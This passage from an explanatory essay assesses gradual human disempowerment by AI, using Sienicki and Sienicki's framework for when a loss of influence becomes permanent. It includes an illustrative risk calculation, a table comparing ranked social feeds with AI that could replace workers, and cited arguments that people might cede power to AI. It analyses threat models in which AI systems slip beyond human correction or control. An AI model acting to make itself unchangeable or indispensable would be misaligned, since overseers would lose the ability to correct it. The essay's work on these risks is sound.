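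Sienicki and Sienicki also separate how much influence people have now from the chance that they will keep or regain it. People under a dictator may have very little influence now but a fairly good chance of regaining it, since dictators die and armies change sides. Even a very long loss of influence doesn't prove that the loss is permanent. Anyone who claims that it is has to explain why people would remain unable to regain influence by any means.

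Their framework divides the total risk of a permanent disaster into two parts:

total risk = (chance of an AI catastrophe × chance that it leads to a permanent loss) + chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh's collapse would count as a catastrophe, whereas a quiet loss of influence could become permanent without one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, that a fifth of such catastrophes would lead to a permanent loss, and that the chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe is 3 per cent. The total chance of a permanent loss is then 5 per cent, and a government that prepared only for catastrophes would overlook more than half of it. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates.

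The table applies their criteria to ranked feeds and to AI that could replace people in most roles.

| Condition for permanence | Ranked feeds in 2026 | AI that can replace people |
|---|---|---|
| People lose influence over major decisions | Measured shifts in opinion are small | Possible if AI does the work of managers, officials and soldiers |
| People can't challenge or change the system | A court has already made Meta change a design | Possible if nobody understands the system or can enforce a ruling |
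| People can't do without the system | Users can leave, and chronological feeds still work | Possible if supplies of food, money and power depend on it |
| People have no realistic way to regain influence | No evidence of this | Possible if votes, strikes and revolts all stop working |

Ranked feeds don't clearly meet any of these conditions. They could make them easier to meet, for instance by keeping voters from noticing a loss of influence or agreeing on a response, but the experiments give no reason to think this effect is large.

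Most versions of the scenario explicitly require AI that replaces people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual, unintended loss of control across many systems, as the argument about feeds does. But in its model the damage begins when AI displaces workers, who then can't afford what they need to survive. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, goes further and ties the danger to AI that matches and then surpasses human intelligence. thezvi argues that people would voluntarily hand AI more and more power even if engineers had learned to make it do what its users and developers want.

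The mathematical results of 2026 make it rash to assume that such AI is far away. But it would change what people are needed for, and the history of feeds can't show how institutions would respond. That history does suggest that companies would be slow to correct mistakes with more powerful AI. Evidence of permanent disempowerment would look different from slow correction. For example, a government might order a change to an important automated system and find that neither its officials nor the company that owned the system could change it or manage without it.
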